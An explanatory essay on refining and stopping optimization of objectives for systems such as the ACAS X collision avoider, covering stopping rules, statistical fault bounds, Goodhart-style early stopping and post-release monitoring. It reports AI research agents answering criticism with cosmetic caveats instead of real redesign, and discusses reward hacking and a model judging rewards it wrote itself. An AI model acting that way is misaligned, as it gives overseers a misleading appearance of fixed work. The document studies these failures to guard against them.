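Agents do much worse when nobody can write the measure down. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers firmly rejected both results. These reviewers knew they were grading an AI's answer to their own question, and two papers are a small sample.

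The agents' response to criticism matters most for an automated loop. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and they raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. In this case the automated review worked fairly well, but the revision failed. The agents made the easiest change that addressed the comment, like a team that doubles the alert cost when pilots complain about contradictory advice.

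*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which the review fails as well. It argues that automated research on hard-to-check questions can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to cause harm. There was a similar risk on a small scale in BIRD, because in RDA and ERA-U the same model wrote the rewards and judged the results. If the model misunderstood a task, it could write a reward for the wrong behavior and then approve that behavior.

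### Which parts to hand over

Writing candidate objectives is the easiest part to delegate, because human experts also make serious mistakes with rewards, a language model can produce eight candidates in minutes, and training exposes most of the bad ones. Agents can also run the experiments and revise the objective against a fixed set of measures, if the team keeps some measures hidden and reads the agents' logs for cheating. If two revisions in a row fail to resolve the reviewers' complaint, a person should look at the problem, because fixing it probably requires a new term in the objective or a different approach.

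A model can do the first ranking when success is easy to see, as with a pressed button. When success depends on force, speed or another quantity that a camera doesn't record, the model needs those measurements too. A team can test whether the model has enough information by giving it two recordings that look alike, one where the force was harmless and one where it was dangerous. If the model rates both the same, it can't detect the dangerous force, and asking it again won't help.

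Someone who knows the system's purpose and didn't write the task description should check it separately. The automated radiotherapy planners described earlier also depended on people to set the planners' priorities correctly. The checker should read the description, write down what good behavior looks like, and compare that with a few policies that the judge rated highly. This would expose missing requirements, such as a limit on how hard the robot may press, and errors in the judge's interpretation of the description.

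BIRD's judge was least accurate on the finalists, so people should also watch those themselves and write comments on them. In the racing game, commenting on one agent per round took little time and raised the number of acceptable results from three to ten.

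## Deciding when to stop and when to reopen

Someone reviewing the finalists can nearly always find one more thing to improve, so a team needs a stopping rule, a condition for ending the rounds. It should write the rule down early, because people who have run out of money or patience easily convince themselves that a system is finished. Five rules are common, and they guarantee very different things.

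| Stop when | What this guarantees | Stops too early if | Stops too late if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every metric at least equals the old system | Nothing the team measures has got worse | The old system has the same fault, or no metric counts it | One metric can improve only at another's expense |
| The weights or the chosen result no longer change | More questions of the same kind would probably change little | The reviewer is tired or has seen only part of the Pareto front | The weights keep shifting although the same result always wins |
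| Reviewers find no new kind of fault | Other kinds are probably rare in the cases they inspect | The same people keep seeing similar cases | Every new case raises a new quibble |
| Another round would cost more than it is likely to gain | The team doesn't knowingly waste effort | Recent rounds only adjusted weights, and a new term would help more | The team is too optimistic about the next round |
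| The budget runs out | Only the cost | Reviewers have just found a serious fault | Results stopped improving several rounds ago |

### Matching the old system

The ACAS X developers required their system to equal or beat TCAS on every metric, and then had to argue for an exception. A committee of the aviation standards body RTCA (2020) handled such exceptions more formally when it approved ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft. Engineers charted ACAS Xu against an existing system, marked every worse result in red or pink, and explained why each was acceptable. For example, ACAS Xu had more minor losses of separation than the existing system but fewer major and hazardous ones.

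This avoids endless tuning, but people can find an explanation for almost any number once they have seen it. A numerical limit is harder to argue away. In one stress test, engineers simulated 13 classes of encounter between two aircraft, with and without a feature that coordinates their turns. The feature reduced near collisions by 45.6% overall but made two classes worse, by 15.9% on average. The engineers treated a class as a "hot spot" only if it got more than 25% worse and had more than 50 near collisions, so neither class qualified. A limit like this is most convincing if the team sets it before running the test.

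### When the answer stops changing

*An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) suggests ending a series of questions either after a fixed number or when the model of the person's preferences reaches a target accuracy. A team can also stop once all the weights it still considers plausible lead to the same result, as a wide range of collision penalties did in the invented warning system.

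A stable answer may also mean that the reviewer has given up. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that interactive optimization often ends after a few iterations, perhaps because the user is satisfied, but perhaps because they are tired or reluctant to give up earlier gains. The result can also depend on the starting point. In Ceyhan's simulations, where a language model played the user, further iterations improved the results. A simple check is to have the reviewer start again from a distant part of the Pareto front and see whether they reach the same answer.

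*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes software with a check of this kind. One application is brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body. A clinician sets limits, such as a bladder dose below 6.01 Gy, and adjusts them after seeing some plans. The software then looks just outside those limits for better plans that the clinician may have missed. In a separate study with AI-generated images, this check made people more confident in their choices. Confidence matters because doubtful users tend to keep searching after they have found a good result, and a brachytherapy patient may be under anesthesia during the search.

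### When reviewers find nothing new

Researchers who analyze interviews call this point saturation. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967, advising researchers to stop collecting data on a topic when new data no longer add anything. In 2006 Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson reviewed 60 interviews with women in two West African countries and found that they had reached saturation within the first twelve. These women had similar backgrounds and answered similar questions, so reaching saturation with a varied set of aircraft encounters would probably take more than twelve.

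A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives reviewers a more precise basis for stopping than "nothing new lately." The chance that the next random case will show a new kind of fault is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases inspected. Suppose reviewers have inspected 200 random encounters and found nine kinds of fault, four of them only once. The chance is then about 4/200, or 2%, so they can expect a new kind within about 50 more encounters. If every kind had turned up several times, they would have better grounds for stopping.

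The formula doesn't work for cases picked for their difficulty. The ACAS Xu engineers, who deliberately simulated difficult encounters, reported "no new areas of concern" in the final version. That is good evidence that the faults they were looking for were gone, but it doesn't give a rate.

### Costs and budgets

Teams usually estimate the gain from another round by extending the trend from earlier ones. If the last three rounds cut needless alerts by 12%, 5% and 2%, the next will probably cut them by about 1%, which may not be worth a week of work. But the trend only covers the kind of change the team has been making, so before stopping for this reason, the team should check whether any long-standing complaint needs a new term in the objective.

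A fixed budget is easy to enforce but takes no account of results. *EvalStop* (2026) compares ways of stopping language model training when the reward model's score no longer reflects real quality. Its method uses scores on separate evaluations to decide when to stop. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss leveled off worked much worse, either ending many healthy runs or catching only half as many bad ones. The method has not yet been shown to work on real training runs, but the comparison favors basing the decision on a measure outside the optimizer's objective.

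### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose reviewers inspect 300 randomly chosen results from the final version and find no fault. If a fraction p of all results were faulty, the chance of a clean sample would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true fault rate were 1%, the chance of finding no faults in 300 results would be 4.9%, and at higher fault rates it would be lower. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. For n clean results, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single fault among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If reviewers overlook one fault in five, the bound for a clean sample rises to 1.25%.

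The bound doesn't hold if the team revised the objective after seeing those 300 results. Suppose a system has 20 separate faults, each affecting a different one in 1,000 results, so that 2% of results are faulty. A sample of 300 will reveal about five of the faults. The engineers fix those five, rerun the same cases and find nothing wrong. The 3/n rule would put the fault rate below 1%, but the other 15 faults still affect 1.5% of results. None of them affected the original 300 cases, so rerunning those cases provides no evidence about them. A fresh sample of 300 would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one.

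A team that keeps drawing samples until one is clean can get a false pass, even if every sample is fresh. If the true fault rate stays at 1%, each sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean sample in ten attempts is about 40%. A team that may make up to ten attempts can keep the overall risk of a false pass at about 5% by requiring about 530 clean results each time.

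A sample of 300 cases has a 99.97% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million cases, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the failure is absent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about 3 million clean cases. Only simulation can supply that many. Each chart in one of the ACAS Xu stress tests, for example, summarizes 300 million simulated encounters.

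Katz and colleagues describe an approach that takes less computation, in which engineers generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic and correct for this afterwards. If they make one type of encounter 1,000 times as common, each near collision in that type of encounter counts as a thousandth of one. It is hard to know which encounters to generate more often, and the estimate still depends on an accurate model of how aircraft behave. Like the automated search for failures, this approach works only for faults that somebody has already defined.

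### Stopping the optimizer before results get worse

A team can also stop the optimizer partway through a round, before overoptimization lowers quality. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping point that provably avoids this decline. They call the written objective the proxy reward and what people actually want the true reward.

Their argument is geometric. They describe each policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces and no dents. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Every reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

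While the point is inside the solid, training can move it straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true one is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point hits a face and has to slide along it. The proxy reward then rises more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall. As training continues onto other faces, the path turns further from the proxy's direction.

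If the path is at an angle α to the proxy's direction, the true direction could be as much as α + θ away from the path. Once that sum exceeds 90°, the true reward might be falling. In terms of quantities a team can calculate, training should stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × |R₁|

where |R₁| is the gain per unit of distance when moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy reward is rising less than half as fast as it did inside the solid. A path at 50° to the proxy is safe, because the true direction is at most 80° away. A path at 70° is not, because the true direction could be 100° away.

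Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. Across 30,400 combinations of world and reward, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. In randomly generated worlds, half of the runs lost almost nothing, while in a world with a cliff to avoid, half lost more than 40%. The rule loses this much reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most would still be rising. It makes sense when a decline would be much worse than a mediocre result.

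The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the angle θ. If the limit is too high, training stops sooner than necessary, and if it is too low, the policy can end up as bad as it would have been without early stopping. The researchers could calculate θ because they had generated both rewards, but a real team would have to estimate it, for example from experts' judgments of some policies.

A commenter on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this assumption leaves out the central problem. In the classic story, the British offered a reward for dead snakes, and people began to farm snakes, which made a previously reasonable measure useless. This doesn't refute the theorem, because such a proxy has a large θ. But a team that hasn't thought of snake farms has no reason to assume a large θ, and if it assumed 90° to be safe, the rule would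 stop training at the start. For the same reason, a team that has counted only collisions and alerts can't tell how far its objective is from one that also counts reversals.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that it is better to pause at the stopping point, ask for more information about the true reward, and then continue training with the improved proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided that the proxy gets steadily more accurate and the limit on θ is always correct. Real reviewers can't guarantee either condition, but the idea gives a team a reason to consult them at the stopping point instead of after a fixed amount of training.

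Some later work looks at a simpler case, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In that case, if 16 responses give better results than 4 or 64, the best number lies between 4 and 64. Finding it still requires some responses whose true quality is known. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), whether quality falls at all depends on how the reward model behaves on the responses it scores highest, and its overall correlation with quality affects only when the fall begins. Good agreement on average therefore doesn't rule out a decline, so reviewers should inspect the highest-scoring results separately.

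Other researchers try to make stopping early unnecessary. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy using people's preferences, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies. The second approach still assumes that the true reward correlates well enough with the proxy, so it doesn't answer the commenter's objection either.

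### Testing and monitoring ACAS Xa

Simulations can be wrong about pilots and sensors, so the engineers also had to test ACAS Xa in flight. Its two developmental flight tests included 279 scripted encounters. The engineers used the data to correct and validate their simulations, heard what pilots thought of the alerts, and found several performance problems to work on. Katz and colleagues explain that such tests aren't meant to prove that a system is safe enough. Even 279 random encounters without a fault would only have shown that the fault rate was below about 1.1%.

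The nine-month operational evaluation that followed, in ordinary traffic across the United States, led engineers to adjust the software that tracks other aircraft and to make the changes to traffic alerts mentioned earlier. A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s had found surveillance problems and led to several changes in alerting, including raising the altitude below which the system stays quiet. In 2026 the pilots who discussed low-altitude encounters wanted lower limits for ACAS Xa, and anyone weighing that request needs to know why engineers once raised such a limit.

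Waiting for collisions would be a very slow way to judge a system after it enters service. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year and have about one mid-air collision every 650 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a new system was no worse than that would take almost 2 billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

Monitoring therefore relies on alerts. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to maneuver, it also broadcasts a message about the instruction and the other aircraft. Regulators, airlines, manufacturers and research organizations collect and analyze these messages. One program combines them with surveillance data on nearby traffic to find out why the alerts occurred. This analysis showed where the TCAS rules conflicted with the structure of the airspace, and the ACAS X developers used it to reduce unwanted alerts. But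 if a system fails to alert in a dangerous encounter, it broadcasts no message, so analysts also need to search radar tracks for encounters that should have triggered an alert. Missed alerts are a particular concern with ACAS Xa, which alerted in fewer very close encounters than TCAS did in EUROCONTROL's tests.

### What should trigger a new round

Reopening an objective can be slow. According to Aerospace America's *Examining the aerospace industry's next-generation software*, it took nearly 15 years after the 2002 collision to prove that a correction to TCAS was safe and get it approved. A new ACAS Xa table takes minutes to compute, but it also has to go through simulation, testing and approval.

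A justified complaint therefore doesn't always justify a new round. At the same 2020 meeting, a representative of the pilots' union ALPA asked RTCA's committee whether engineers could patch TCAS to stop needless alerts at Denver. The airport's altitude puts TCAS in a more sensitive mode, and it issues alerts as aircraft turn towards parallel runways. Members answered that the old code was hard to maintain, that any change would need extensive testing, and that ACAS Xa already addressed the problem. An FAA representative offered to ask colleagues to work with the airport in the meantime. The members' answer was sensible if airlines adopt ACAS Xa soon, but until then pilots at Denver have to live with the alerts or with changed procedures.

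The table suggests triggers for a new round. The team should agree on them before release, when nobody yet has a mistake to defend.

| Trigger | Who may call a round | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| An accident or near accident that the system should have prevented | The regulator or an independent safety investigator | Decide whether to restrict the system or restore the previous version |
| A metric passes a limit set before release | The monitoring team | Rule out a data error, then inspect individual cases |
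| Results get worse for one group, as they did for type O lung candidates | The monitoring team or the group's representatives | Compare results before and after the last change |
| Users report a kind of fault that is not in the log | Any user or reviewer with a documented case | Search for similar cases |
| The system has to handle new aircraft, patients or tasks | The operator or the developer | Add reference cases for the new conditions |
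| The developer replaces the optimizer | The developer, who has to repeat the final tests | Run the old objective with the new optimizer |

The last trigger is easy to overlook because the objective hasn't changed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude proxy can be useful if the optimizer's abilities are limited enough. An objective that worked well with a weak optimizer may therefore fail with a stronger one.

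Too many triggers would keep a team permanently busy. If the team checks 20 metrics every month and each has a 5% chance of passing its limit by luck, it can expect one false alarm a month. The team can set limits that are harder to pass or wait for a second month's data before revising anything, unless the possible harm is serious. Restoring an earlier version doesn't require a new round, and one person on duty should be able to do it at once if that version is known to be safer.

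The developers shouldn't be able to dismiss a request on their own, because they have the most work to lose and may have grown used to the fault. A named person outside the development team should answer each request in writing by a fixed date. The ACAS X program already records every proposed change, the reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and how engineers verified the changes made. Keeping the rejected proposals is especially useful because, if the same complaint comes back from another airport or hospital, the team can see why it said no and check whether that reason still holds.
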